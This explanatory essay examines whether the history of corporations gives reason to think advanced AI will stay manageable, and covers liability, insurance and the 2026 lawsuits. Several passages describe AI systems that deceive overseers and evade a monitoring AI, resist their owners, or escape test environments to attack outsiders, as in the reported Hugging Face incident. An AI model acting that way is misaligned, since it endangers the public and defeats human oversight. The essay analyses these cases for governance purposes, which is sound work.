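# Defending the analogy between corporations and advanced AI: the optimists' replies and the objections to them

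## The corporate analogy and the differences said to break it

The corporate analogy compares advanced AI systems to corporations, as powerful agents whose goals differ from those of humanity. It is part of the debate over existential risk from AI, which is the risk that AI systems will cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. AI risk proponents hold that this risk is serious. Optimists hold that the record of corporations gives real reason to expect advanced AI to stay manageable. People have lived with joint-stock companies since the seventeenth century. The largest can do things that no individual can, and they pursue many goals that the public would not choose. They have done harm, but people have mostly kept it within bounds.

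AI risk proponents answer with disanalogies, differences between corporations and advanced AI that stop a conclusion about one from carrying over to the other. An AI system may think faster than any board, copy itself, or need no staff. Optimists reply that companies will own the AI systems, and the law already binds companies. They also argue that capabilities will improve gradually, that diffusion (the spread of a technology into use across firms and society, as distinct from its invention) will put the gains in many hands, and that institutions will have time to adapt. Much of the disagreement is about irreversible failure, meaning a failure after which people can no longer correct course, so any lesson comes too late. Legislatures have often tightened company law after a fraud or a crash, but they can do this only if people survive the failure and are still in charge.

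### What a corporation is, and why it counts as an agent

A corporation is an organisation that the law treats as a person in its own right. *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures* (Kuipers, 2012) describes it as an artificial legal entity that the state creates. It can own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued, and be prosecuted and punished. A board of directors oversees it on behalf of the shareholders, managers run it and staff do the work. The company can continue as all these people come and go, and it has no natural lifespan. Unlike a human being, it can split, merge with another of its kind or own one outright.

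Lawyers have never agreed on what a corporation is. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, sets out the main theories. On the aggregate theory, a corporation is shorthand for a web of agreements among natural persons. On fiction and concession theories, the state creates it and it has no existence outside the law. Realists think that a corporation acquires interests and an identity of its own, beyond those of the people in it. The corporate analogy requires only that a company behaves as an agent does, so it does not depend on realism, though it sounds like a realist idea.

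Following the standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, the computer scientist Kuipers defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. That definition includes thermostats, so Kuipers adds knowledge and inference. A company keeps some of its knowledge in databases and reports and most of it in the minds and skills of its staff. It draws some conclusions through fixed business processes. In other cases, one person makes a decision and colleagues check it against the company's goals before anyone acts.

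Philosophers have a stricter definition of agency. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) reports that Christian List, building on work with Philip Pettit, requires an intentional agent to have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on both. A company's accounts and forecasts meet the first requirement, its targets meet the second, and its staff and budget meet the third. Critics reply that a group has intentions only in an "as-if" sense, by analogy with people or because a court has decided to treat it as having them. That objection matters a good deal for questions of blame but less for questions of danger, because a system that fairly reliably brings about some result will do so whether or not anything inside it truly wants the result.

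A very small firm is not really distinct from the people who run it, but Kuipers argues that a large one is, using the example of Apple, which dismissed its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. Kuipers describes this as a corporate body making a decision, though it can also be described as office politics among senior managers. If Apple and Jobs had been one agent, Kuipers argues, Apple could not have fired him. The checks among a company's parts usually stop even a founder or a chief executive from changing its priorities very much.

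Companies are also more capable than individuals in some respects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes speed, collective and quality superintelligence, which roughly mean thinking faster, thinking with many minds at once, and thinking better. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, places corporations closest to the collective kind, though Bostrom reserves that term for systems much more powerful than any present human group. Still, a company can design every part of a smartphone, or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, because each of those jobs can be divided into many tasks that one person can do.

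An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with limited human direction. People worry about misalignment in such systems, which is a mismatch between what an agent pursues and what the people it serves or affects want. Corporations show misalignment in two places, one of which is inside the company. Economists call the party who delegates a task the principal and the party who carries it out the agent. In this sense, shareholders are principals and the managers who run the business for them are agents. Managers know things that shareholders do not, and can use this to their own advantage. Because shareholders cannot see all that managers know or do, managers can earn more than the minimum needed to hire them, and this excess is called an agency rent.

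The analogy usually relies on the other mismatch, between the company and everyone else. A for-profit company exists to increase shareholder value, while people outside it want other things, such as clean rivers and safe products. Kuipers reviews the case law and finds the conflict less severe than commonly thought. In *Dodge v. Ford* (1919), a Michigan court held that directors must run a business primarily for the profit of its stockholders. But directors may lawfully weigh the interests of employees, customers and the community if they can justify doing so by the long-term interests of shareholders. A company with large holdings of coastal property could defend heavy spending against climate change on that ground. Many companies do not use this freedom, and instead lobby to change the laws that restrain them or treat fines as a cost of doing business. A contributor to Edge claims more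 broadly that corporations and nation states have already developed goals out of line with those of their creators, their owners and the people they influence.

Kuipers does not expect this to end in extinction. The worst outcome in that essay is subjugation, with humans in something like the position of chickens or dairy cows, and Kuipers thinks even this is avoidable. Kuipers calls the risk of a takeover by intelligent machines "very small".

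### Grace's substitution

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, turned the comparison into an argument in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She first lays out what she takes to be the ordinary case for existential risk from AI, in three premises with reasons for each. Near the end, she restates the whole case with "corporation" in place of "AI".

Grace's first premise is that any given superhuman AI system is likely to be goal-directed. People will pay for goal-directed systems because they are useful, and machine learning may produce them even when nobody intends it. "Coherence arguments" also suggest that a system with some goals will come to pursue them more consistently over time, because an agent whose preferences conflict defeats its own purposes. Most of this applies to companies too. Investors want firms that pursue goals, and a firm whose departments work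 against each other has a reason to reorganise. Grace leaves the wording about machine learning in place, though it does not apply to companies, and remarks that a couple of pieces do not transfer but do not seem essential.

The second premise is that the outcomes these systems aim for will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe. Grace gives three reasons. The first is that useful goals that are not disastrous are hard to find, because almost any goal gives an agent some reason to seek control over resources, and because human values are supposedly so fragile that a future built on nearly the right ones could still be worth almost nothing. The second is that disastrous goals that look useful for a while are easy to find. Her example for AI is a system whose sole objective is to maximise company revenue, and it applies to corporations almost unchanged. The third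 is that nobody has a dependable way of giving a powerful system any particular goal, and boards of directors have the same trouble with companies. Kuipers gives some independent support for the claim about resources, observing that companies that fail to accumulate and protect wealth tend to disappear, so the survivors are mostly ones that do.

The third premise is that if most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because together they could take control of it from humans. They might do so quickly, through powerful new technology or a cycle of self-improvement, or slowly, by using their greater intelligence to gather power and resources. Companies seem well placed to do it slowly. Kuipers notes that they already control a large portion of the world's wealth and productive capacity, that compound interest favours an owner who never dies, and that the biggest negotiate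 with sovereign states as peers.

Together, the premises imply that corporations will very probably ruin the future, which hardly anyone believes. Grace grants that the argument points to real problems with corporations, but people do not generally consider them existentially deadly. She adds that people have kept these problems under control, "for some definition of 'under control'".

If an argument of a certain form leads to a false conclusion about one kind of agent, then either one of its premises is false of that agent or the conclusion does not follow from the premises. Either way, the same form of words cannot establish the conclusion about a different kind of agent unless something is added. Grace considers what a defender might add: that corporations consist of humans, who can rein them in to some degree, or that corporations are not smart enough or not coherent enough. Any of these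 might be right, but she concludes that the original argument must then mention it and show that it holds for corporations and fails for AI. She does not conclude that AI is safe. At the end of the essay she calls existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but says she cannot see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

The argument depends on the corporate record being as good as Grace thinks it is, and there are two reasons for caution. First, the slow version of the third premise sets no date, so a few centuries without a corporate takeover count heavily against a quick catastrophe but less heavily against a gradual loss of control, which a pessimist about corporations might say is under way. Second, *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace, observes that the strongest human organisations are states, and that the largest risks should come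 from the strongest agents. States have built nuclear arsenals and have apparently come close to using them many times. Some have seized great power over their own people and brought disaster on them. Companies might have behaved in the same way if governments had let them keep nuclear weapons. The reply concludes only that the corporate record alone may seem to undermine the case for AI risk, but that once governments are included, it is unclear whether the record undermines that case or supports it.

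### Three uses of the analogy

People who accept the comparison use it in quite different ways. Robert Miles, who makes explanatory videos about AI safety, sorts them into three groups and remarks that they divide mostly by politics.

Some use the analogy to criticise corporations. They argue that if misaligned superintelligence is a danger, and corporations are misaligned superintelligences, then corporations are a danger now, and society should control them much more tightly or abolish them. Common Dreams (2017), a progressive American news site, published an essay of this kind that opens with Stephen Hawking's and Elon Musk's warnings about AI. Others use the analogy to reassure people about AI. They argue that corporations have helped to bring about an enormous rise in human wealth and well-being, with fairly minor side effects, so if corporations are misaligned superintelligences, nobody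 need fear AI. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*, an early example, also discusses the objection that organisations are not really intelligences of the relevant kind because they lack a human being's versatility: no company is the best in the world at composing music, proving theorems and picking stocks all at once.

Still others treat corporations as a source of lessons. Companies cause trouble, but societies have found ways to keep them in check that let them do useful work without killing everyone, and some of those methods might transfer to AI. Miles examines this version.

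Optimists and AI risk proponents disagree about two uses of the analogy, as reassurance and as a source of lessons. Its third use, as an accusation, concerns corporations, and one could accept all of it without learning anything about AI. Reassurance and lessons are easy to confuse, but they require different evidence. Reassurance requires that the restraints on companies, or others as good, are likely to hold AI systems too, while lessons require only a restraint that people could copy with some effort.

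To keep the comparison from becoming circular, Miles makes the simplifying assumption that corporations do not themselves use AI systems. That assumption is now outdated, and some of the optimists' best arguments start from the opposite one. The economist Robin Hanson, for example, expects AI systems to operate inside companies that answer to the courts.

### The differences

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, went through the ways in which corporations fall short of a superintelligence in a piece called "Corporations vs. superintelligences". The comparison there is with a "paperclip maximizer", a hypothetical AI system of very great ability that wants only to fill the world with paperclips. Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein took up some of the same points in a reply to Grace. Between them they name these differences:

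- A company consists of people, who have goals of their own and do not all pull in the same direction. An executive may pass up a profit for fear of personal legal trouble, and a plan to harm every director, employee and shareholder would find few hands to carry it out. A paperclip maximizer has no members who might object.
- Companies far outperform individuals at work that divides into parallel pieces, such as designing an airliner, but at strategy they do little better than their best person. A firm of Microsoft's size that had to play Go in 2010 could have fielded its strongest player and would still have lost to the world champion (Miles's own model of group ability also shows steeply diminishing returns). An AI system might think of strategies that have never occurred to any human.
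- Hiring more people lets a company do more things at once, but nobody in it thinks any faster. No number of programmers could write an operating system in one minute, as AISafety.info puts it. An AI system might think and act before people or companies could react.
- Companies show little interest in improving the way they reason, and they cannot redesign the brains of their employees. Extremely few, for instance, run internal prediction markets, in which staff bet on future events and so pool what they know. An AI system could rework its own algorithms and use the gains to rework them again.
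- A growing company has to take on new people, who must explain things to one another in words, and Jenner and Treutlein stress how much it loses because its members share only some of their values and coordinate imperfectly. An AI system with more computing power could run more copies of itself, all working towards the same end, or could become one larger mind.
- Every company lives among other companies of its own size, alliances of greater size, governments, trading partners and an opinionated public, and all of these think at human speed. One AI project might be only two months ahead of the next. If its system improved quickly enough, two months could become a lead that nobody else could close.
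- Courts and public opinion can punish directors and managers personally, and liability, a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, threatens the company's own funds. Liability deters less when the wrongdoer is judgment-proof, that is, unable to pay the damages a court could award. An AI system that could invent decisive technology or manipulate people at will might have no reason to bargain with anyone, or to obey a court.

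Jenner and Treutlein worry more about AI than about corporations mainly because corporations have no clear way of becoming more powerful than humanity. One company employs a small fraction of the world's people, and groups of people cannot scale up their abilities as far as AI systems might. This answers Grace directly by adding something the basic case left out, but it also changes the case. Grace's version concerns systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human. Jenner and Treutlein expect people to keep building stronger systems until some system or group of systems could overpower everyone. They expect this because some of the things people want are very hard to achieve and because competition pushes rivals to build stronger systems. They also think that economic incentives could lead to very bad outcomes in the long term even without AI, only far more slowly.

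Nearly everything on the list is a property of an imagined system, and Yudkowsky presents the items as possible dissimilarities that matter to the extent that one believes them. He thinks anyone who does believe them would commit a fallacy by inferring from "corporations are tolerable" that "superintelligences are no more dangerous than corporations." He also thinks that claiming corporations are the real danger changes the subject, unless someone has first shown that superintelligence is harmless or very unlikely.

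### When a difference matters

Matthew Barnett doubts that such comparisons can prove much for either side. In "Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies" (2024), Barnett complains that people choose an analogy for the image it evokes. A writer who compares AI to a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming now and tear off its keeper's face later, could as easily have chosen a golden retriever, and nothing known about AI systems favours the chimpanzee. Barnett accepts analogies that explain a new idea, but considers them weak evidence unless someone gathers all the relevant cases, frightening and comforting alike, and works out how often things went wrong. Corporations are one of the essay's examples, and the complaint fits them well because the record looks very different once one adds states with nuclear weapons to the sample.

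One response, which Barnett recommends, is to give up on analogies and argue about AI systems directly. Another is to hold the analogy to a stricter standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) reviews philosophers' work on what a good analogy requires. In an argument from analogy, we note that a source and a target are alike in some known respects and that the source has a further feature, then infer that the target has it too. Here the source is the corporation, the target is advanced AI, and the further feature is having stayed tolerable. Counting similarities and differences does not show whether the inference is good, because most of them have no bearing on the conclusion.

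In an example from English law, the House of Lords in 1932 held a ginger beer maker liable to a woman who fell ill because there was a dead snail in her bottle. The court argued that the maker owed her reasonable care because harm was foreseeable and she had no chance to examine the contents before drinking. A later court extended the principle to an engineering firm whose careless repairs had caused a lift to collapse. But the principle did not cover a workman injured by a defective crane. A crane is as much like a bottle of ginger beer as a lift is, but the workman had been able to inspect the crane and even knew of its defects, and the duty of care depended on the victim having no such opportunity.

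The philosopher Paul Bartha developed a general theory of this kind of reasoning. On his account, someone who argues from analogy must first say what connects the source's known features to the further feature they want to infer in the target. The argument fails if the target lacks something that connection depends on. Bartha calls such a difference a critical disanalogy. Mary Hesse, in an older account, rejects an analogy whenever the two sides differ in some essential property. The problem with her rule is that whether a property is essential depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw.

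A difference between corporations and advanced AI matters to the analogy only if it disables the mechanism that kept corporations tolerable. Optimists therefore have to identify that mechanism, not just point out that things have been fine so far. Candidates include courts that can take a company's money, employees who can refuse or resign, competitors, and the slowness of large organisations, which Miles thinks is a big part of why governments can keep up with them. Grace mentions a more general one, which is that self-interest keeps even particularly evil people from doing anything very objectionable most of the time. Society relies on this a great deal, but she adds that such incentives probably restrain a smaller range of characters when the creature in question is more capable. AI risk proponents have to do more than find a difference. The properties of future AI systems are not yet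 settled, so a critic can always imagine another way they would differ from companies, and most such differences will leave every restraint in place.

Many companies pay dividends and no AI system does, but courts, employees and competitors do not restrain companies through dividends. Charities and other non-profit corporations pay none, and they are just as subject to the courts.

Companies also depend on their employees, which may be part of what keeps them from doing something monstrous. If a company asked its staff to take part, enough of them might refuse, leak the plan or go to the police to stop it. An AI system that could do all the work itself would not face this restraint, however closely it resembled a company in other ways. An optimist would then have to dispute that people will build systems so independent of human help, or identify another possible restraint, such as the owner's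 fear of a ruinous lawsuit.

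## AI owned by companies that can be sued

A court can take money from a company that owns an AI system, even though it can't fine or imprison the system itself. Hanson based an argument for optimism on this fact in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), an essay in the online magazine Quillette. He was answering people who wanted to halt AI research, including the ten thousand signatories of a petition for a six-month pause and Yudkowsky, who had called for an indefinite worldwide shutdown. Hanson thinks the most likely future is "lawful capitalism", in which change is fast but mostly gradual and AI systems work for organisations that have to obey the law.

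### Hanson's argument

Hanson notes that large organisations supply today's AI systems, and he expects the best system in each field to have many rivals of similar ability. This answers the worry that a single project's short lead could become permanent. If rivals stay close behind, an unhappy customer can change supplier, and no owner has a system that leaves everyone else helpless.

He then argues that when a system misbehaves, the organisation that made it and its customers bear most of the losses. Unlike a company's managers, an AI system has no savings to lose and no fear of prison. But the people who make and sell the system have savings and fear prison, so the usual incentives still apply to them.

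Because makers and customers bear the cost, they have good reason to test and monitor their systems. Hanson offers testing as a substitute for employees who might refuse to take part in a crime. He defines a system's values as whatever its actions reveal. A maker can observe those actions in ordinary use, then put the system in unusual situations to see whether it behaves differently or tries to deceive. Hanson points out that people also act strangely in strange conditions and lie when they can get away with it. Organisations, he says, already deal with this by testing people and watching them more closely when circumstances change.

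Finally, courts and competitors punish makers who neglect this work. In Hanson's view, an AI system needs no reason of its own to obey a court, because the court deals with its owner. He writes that economists credit peace among humans mostly to legal punishment and social disapproval rather than conscience, so he worries less than others do that AI systems may lack human morals.

These claims depend on one another. Owners who do not pay for failures have little reason to look for them, and competitors cannot win customers from a careless firm if nobody can tell it is careless. Hanson responds separately to the fear that an AI system might out-think everyone or rapidly improve itself, arguing that innovation has nearly always come in small steps.

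### Costs that fall on other people

The claim about who pays is plausible for ordinary faults. In *Can't we limit damage from AI systems*, AISafety.info describes a hypothetical household robot that stabs its owner when asked to put a knife in the dishwasher. The owner or the surviving family can sue the manufacturer and buy another brand next time, so manufacturers gradually learn to build robots that do not do this.

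The claim is weaker when the victim is neither the maker nor a customer. Hanson accepts that competition sometimes leads firms to pollute or to cheat customers in ways they cannot see, but he considers such cases rare. He compares the worst failures of AI systems to military coups and to managers who steal from a firm's owners, and thinks that these seldom threaten the rest of the world. The coup is an odd example, since it harms a whole country and not just the government that employed the soldiers. If some failures might hurt outsiders more than the makers, Hanson would extend liability law to cover them and perhaps require the makers to carry insurance. This is a large concession, because these are the failures that AI risk proponents worry about.

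Extending liability solves the problem only if the firm can pay. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), an article on AI systems that give legal help, draws on the legal economist Steven Shavell's point that a party that cannot fully pay for the harm it does will disregard any liability beyond its assets, for which it is judgment-proof.

Suppose that a precaution costs $2 billion and cuts the chance of a $1 trillion harm by one percentage point. It prevents an expected loss of $10 billion, so it is well worth buying for society. But the firm that would have to buy it has only $100 billion in assets, and a court could take no more than that. The precaution therefore saves the firm an expected loss of only $1 billion, which is less than it costs, so the firm declines it.

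The firm declines the precaution even though, in this example, the law makes it fully liable, the courts work perfectly and everybody knows the odds. A firm would need $200 billion for the precaution to pay for itself, or $400 billion if the victims had only an even chance of winning their case. The $100 billion firm also gains nothing from a measure that would reduce a $1 trillion disaster to a $200 billion one, because either would bankrupt it.

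*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which examines insurance for the most advanced AI systems, reports that empirical studies of environmental liability have found strong evidence of this effect. The effect can also arise with harms far smaller than $1 trillion. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* notes that early-stage companies with limited funds often provide AI legal help, and that many of them use their terms of service to limit what a customer can claim.

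The standard remedy is compulsory insurance. It gives a judgment-proof firm a reason to take precautions, even though the firm has no more to lose than before, because an insurer that prices risk well will charge it lower premiums if it does. The firm therefore pays the expected cost of a disaster every year through its premiums instead of ignoring it. The law has to make the policy compulsory because the firm has no interest in insuring itself against damages it would never pay.

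In the illustration, a policy covering the full $1 trillion would solve the problem, because the precaution would reduce the insurer's expected payout by $10 billion and could reduce the premium by as much, but it is hard to see who would write such a policy. *Foom Liability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that the most ambitious AI laboratories carry insurance against roughly $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. With $100 billion of cover in addition to its own $100 billion, the firm in the example would save $2 billion by taking the precaution, which is exactly what the precaution costs. With $10 billion of cover, it would save only $1.1 billion and still would not take the precaution.

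Insurers might also refuse to cover advanced AI systems. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that by the 1980s American liability law had become so unpredictable that makers of vaccines and aeroplanes, day-care providers and even municipalities could not afford insurance, or sometimes could not get it at all. If the law required insurance to run an advanced AI system and nobody sold it, the requirement would amount to a ban. The LessWrong post describes this worry as a first reaction, but concludes that compulsory insurance would be a modest improvement on any likely pause or ban.

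### Charging for near misses

Hanson proposed a more unusual remedy in a blog post, *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is a nickname for a very fast AI takeover. In this scenario, an AI system working to improve itself finds a huge, secret innovation, and its abilities grow by many orders of magnitude. Its values change along the way, but its owners notice nothing alarming, or do nothing about it, until the system can hide its plans or resist its owners, and it then kills everyone.

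Hanson thinks a full disaster requires so many specific things to happen that near misses should be much more common. A system might try to hide its plans and fail, or escape its owners but lack the abilities to do existential damage. If owners had to pay heavily for near misses, and more for closer ones, they would work to avoid them, and much of that work would also help prevent a disaster too large for anyone to pay for.

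The proposal combines rules that courts already use. In most accidents, such as car crashes, the person who caused the damage is liable only if he or she was careless. For activities where it is hard to judge how much care is enough, such as using dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, the law imposes strict liability, so the victim need not prove carelessness. Hanson would apply strict liability to certain harms involving AI. He would also add punitive damages, a charge on top of compensation, and make owners at substantial risk of liability prove that they could pay. The sum owed would be:

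D = (M + H) × F^N

Here D is the damages and H is the harm that the victims suffered. M is a fixed amount greater than zero, which ensures that even a small harm is expensive, and F is a multiplier greater than one. N counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm:

- the system was improving itself;
- it acted as an agent;
- it had a wide scope of tasks;
- it deceived people intentionally;
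- its owner monitored it negligently;
- its values changed greatly;
- it fought its owner for control of itself;
- it stole property that did not belong to its owner.

Hanson leaves M and F open for debate. For example, if M is $1 million and F is 2, the owner of an AI system that does $10 million of harm owes $88 million if three conditions contributed and about $2.8 billion if all eight did. Raising F to 3 increases those sums to $297 million and about $72 billion. Yudkowsky, who disagrees with Hanson about almost everything else here, commented, "If this liability regime were enforced worldwide, I could see it actually helping."

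The legal scholar Gabriel Weil developed a similar idea in more detail in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and hides this from its human overseers and from a weaker AI system that monitors it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensation comes to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average, an expected harm of $2 billion. Weil would make the companies responsible pay this $2 billion too, as punitive damages of $20 million to each participant.

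Hanson's formula has the court count conditions instead of estimating the odds of a disaster that did not happen, but the result depends heavily on the multiplier, F. To reach Weil's total with M at $1 million and three conditions present, F would have to be about 5.7. With the same F and all eight conditions, a $10 million harm would bring damages of roughly $12 trillion, and the owner would be judgment-proof again. Near-miss damages can work only while they stay below what the firm, or its insurer, can pay.

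Weil's method relies on punitive damages, which American courts normally award only for malice or recklessness, and plaintiffs could seldom prove either in a case about AI. Courts also dislike punitive awards that are a large multiple of the compensation, and in Weil's example they are 200 times as large. He replies that state courts can change these rules and that legislatures could do it faster. He adds that regulators also have to estimate the odds, at least implicitly, and that a jury has the advantage of knowing how a particular system failed.

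Critics of both proposals reply, partly on legal grounds, that there may be no near miss to sue over. Courts compensate people for harm, so if engineers catch a system hiding its plans before it has hurt anyone, nobody has a claim for damages. Hanson answers that by a near miss he means an event in which somebody gets hurt, the owner had a duty to prevent it, and at least one of the eight conditions was present. This definition makes his proposal legally workable, but it excludes the cases where engineers catch the system before it hurts anyone.

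The other part of the objection is that an AI system clever enough to overpower its owners might also be clever enough to behave well until it was sure of succeeding. Weil accepts that his scheme works badly if small disasters are unlikely to come before a large one, or if the cheapest ways of preventing small disasters do little to prevent large ones. He sees no strong reason to expect either.

The firm needs another $1 billion of expected savings before it will buy the $2 billion precaution. If the precaution also cuts the chance of a near miss by five percentage points, damages of $20 billion for a near miss would provide that. If it cuts the chance by only half a point, the damages would have to be $200 billion, twice what the firm owns.

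### If an AI system can escape the court

AISafety.info objects to Hanson's whole approach, arguing that competition and liability work only if AI systems stay within the legal system. An AI system might bypass the legal system, take control of it or destroy it. If it had already dismantled the courts and the army, customers could not switch to a competing product.

Optimists can answer that courts can still reach the owner even if they can't reach the software. A company has bank accounts and offices, and its directors have homes. The threat of a lawsuit also has to influence only them, and only while they are deciding what to train and release. Weil makes the related point that the expectation of liability shapes a company's decisions more than the actual awards do.

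This is a good answer when an AI system does a lot of damage but society carries on. If the system destroys the courts, an owner who foresaw this would also foresee that nobody would be left to enforce a judgment. Weil also grants that a harm might be so disruptive that the legal system no longer functions, and he wants near-miss damages for that reason.

Human extinction would kill the owner too, and this more basic motive for care may well count for more than any lawsuit. But an owner's life, like a firm's $100 billion, is a limited stake, and an owner who considers only that stake will accept risks that are far too high for everyone else. An owner who believes a rival will run the same risk anyway may also see little point in holding back.

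*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that because people cannot perfectly monitor or control their AI agents, some harms will be impractical to prevent, and holding the human principal accountable for those harms deters nothing. This is slightly overstated, because under strict liability a company that cannot make a system safe still has a reason not to release it. But the company's only choice is then to release the system or shelve it, and a company that expects large profits will often release it.

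People also have to know who the owner is. *How to Count AIs* warns against letting users release anonymous agents into the economy, and suggests that the law might eventually require each capable agent to have a registered, company-like entity that can be reliably traced to a human being.

### Who answers for an AI agent

Under current law AI is property. It has no rights or duties, and therefore no liability of its own, as *Operational Agency* (2026) explains. Hanson's argument works only if some person or company is responsible nearly every time an AI agent causes harm, but legal scholars have recently identified cases where nobody might be.

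According to *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026), liability for AI under tort law, which covers compensation for wrongs, depends mainly on how much control the user had over the system's output and whether the developer could have foreseen its uses and harms. With a chatbot that only answers questions, responsibility tends to fall on the user. As systems do more by themselves, the user has less control, and attention shifts to the developer. But an agent that learns or adapts might do something the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, which creates what the philosopher Andreas Matthias called a "responsibility gap".

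Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, tries to close the gap with rules that courts already apply to people. If the system was only a tool, the ordinary law on defective products and inadequate warnings applies. If a user and a system planned something together, Yao compares the case with those of independent contractors and professional advisers. For the hardest cases, in which the agent drifts away from its task, Yao draws on both strict product liability, which falls on the developer, and the law on employers. Employers are usually liable for what their staff do at work, even on a small detour, but not for what an employee does on a "frolic", a journey entirely of the employee's own. A court would consult the log of the agent's exchanges with the user to find out where the agent left its authorised task.

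*Agents of Chaos* (2026) finds no established legal doctrine for failures of autonomous agents, but it describes two routes by which scholars think victims might recover money from developers. They are product liability for a defective design and unjust enrichment, under which a court can make a company give up profits it earned unfairly at others' expense. New precedents may come slowly because, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out, most tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, and these leave almost nothing to guide later courts.

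Uncertainty about liability weakens the incentive to take precautions, even for a firm that could afford to pay damages. A company that sees a 50% chance of escaping liability will value a precaution half as much as it would if liability were certain. Weil therefore wants legislatures to set the rules in advance.

### The California lawsuit and the federal investigation

American authorities have begun to test how far an owner's responsibility for its AI extends. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July incident in which its AI agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment.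 California has a lot to lose if it scares the industry away, because AI brought $366 billion of venture capital into the state in 2026, about half linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus.

The state claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about its safeguards, and that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. According to *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* in International Business Times UK, the state is asking for court orders, the return of money or property acquired through unfair competition, the surrender of profits and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on either claim.

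If Bonta wins, the case will show that a state can hold an owner responsible for what its agents did to strangers, even during an internal test of experimental models. That would support Hanson's view that the law can reach the owner, but it would be weaker evidence on whether money deters. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would come to $400,000. A court might count many more, but penalties on this scale are far smaller than Weil's damages for the risk of catastrophe. The court orders could matter more. The judgment-proof problem does not limit them, because they do not depend on how much OpenAI owns. But they work more like regulation than liability, since a judge would have to decide what safe testing requires.

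The allegations also bear on Hanson's expectation that makers would monitor their systems in detail because monitoring is cheap and failures are expensive. California Attorney General Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and that, by its own account, it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. Bonta also objects that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from AI companies' unsafe experiments, a cost that Hanson's claim about who pays leaves out.

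OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Hanson would expect roughly this response from a company after an embarrassing failure. OpenAI also complained that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. If so, competition offers customers limited protection, because they cannot avoid the problem by switching suppliers.

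The case supports Hanson more strongly on near misses. Bonta reports that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Not all of these incidents were attacks on outsiders, and many may have harmed nobody, but present systems clearly fail in visible ways before they can do anything catastrophic. On Bonta's account, the July attack would meet at least two of Hanson's eight conditions, since the systems were agents and their owner monitored them negligently. None of this shows that a much more capable system would also fail visibly before it could cause a catastrophe.

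Florida has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over harm that the state says ChatGPT did to users, including children (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Suing executives personally puts pressure on the people who make the decisions, but it adds little to the money available after a very large disaster.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is also investigating. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The news site Axios had reported the subpoenas first, in Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi,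 *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). By 4 November it had announced no formal action against either company and given no date for the testimony (Infobae, *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación*, 2026).

The FTC's investigation is not an accusation and may end without a case, but it can still bring facts to light. The demands run to more than 50 pages for each company and cover safety incidents, safeguards and marketing materials, so the FTC could compare what the companies told the public with what they knew. In the papers for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. This is some evidence that legal pressure on an owner can affect how it builds AI systems, though the warning doesn't show that the models have become safer.

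FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests go on to hack someone (*OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*, The News International). According to Infobae, he concludes from the logs that the systems were following instructions, not acting on their own. OpenAI, however, described the July attack as evidence that capable agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed". A court can treat the agents much like any other dangerous tool if Ferguson is right, but if OpenAI is right, the attack is closer to Yao's cases of drift, where the law is least settled. Bonta's case may not depend on who is right, because he argues that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack either way.

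## Giving AI systems a legal standing like that of companies

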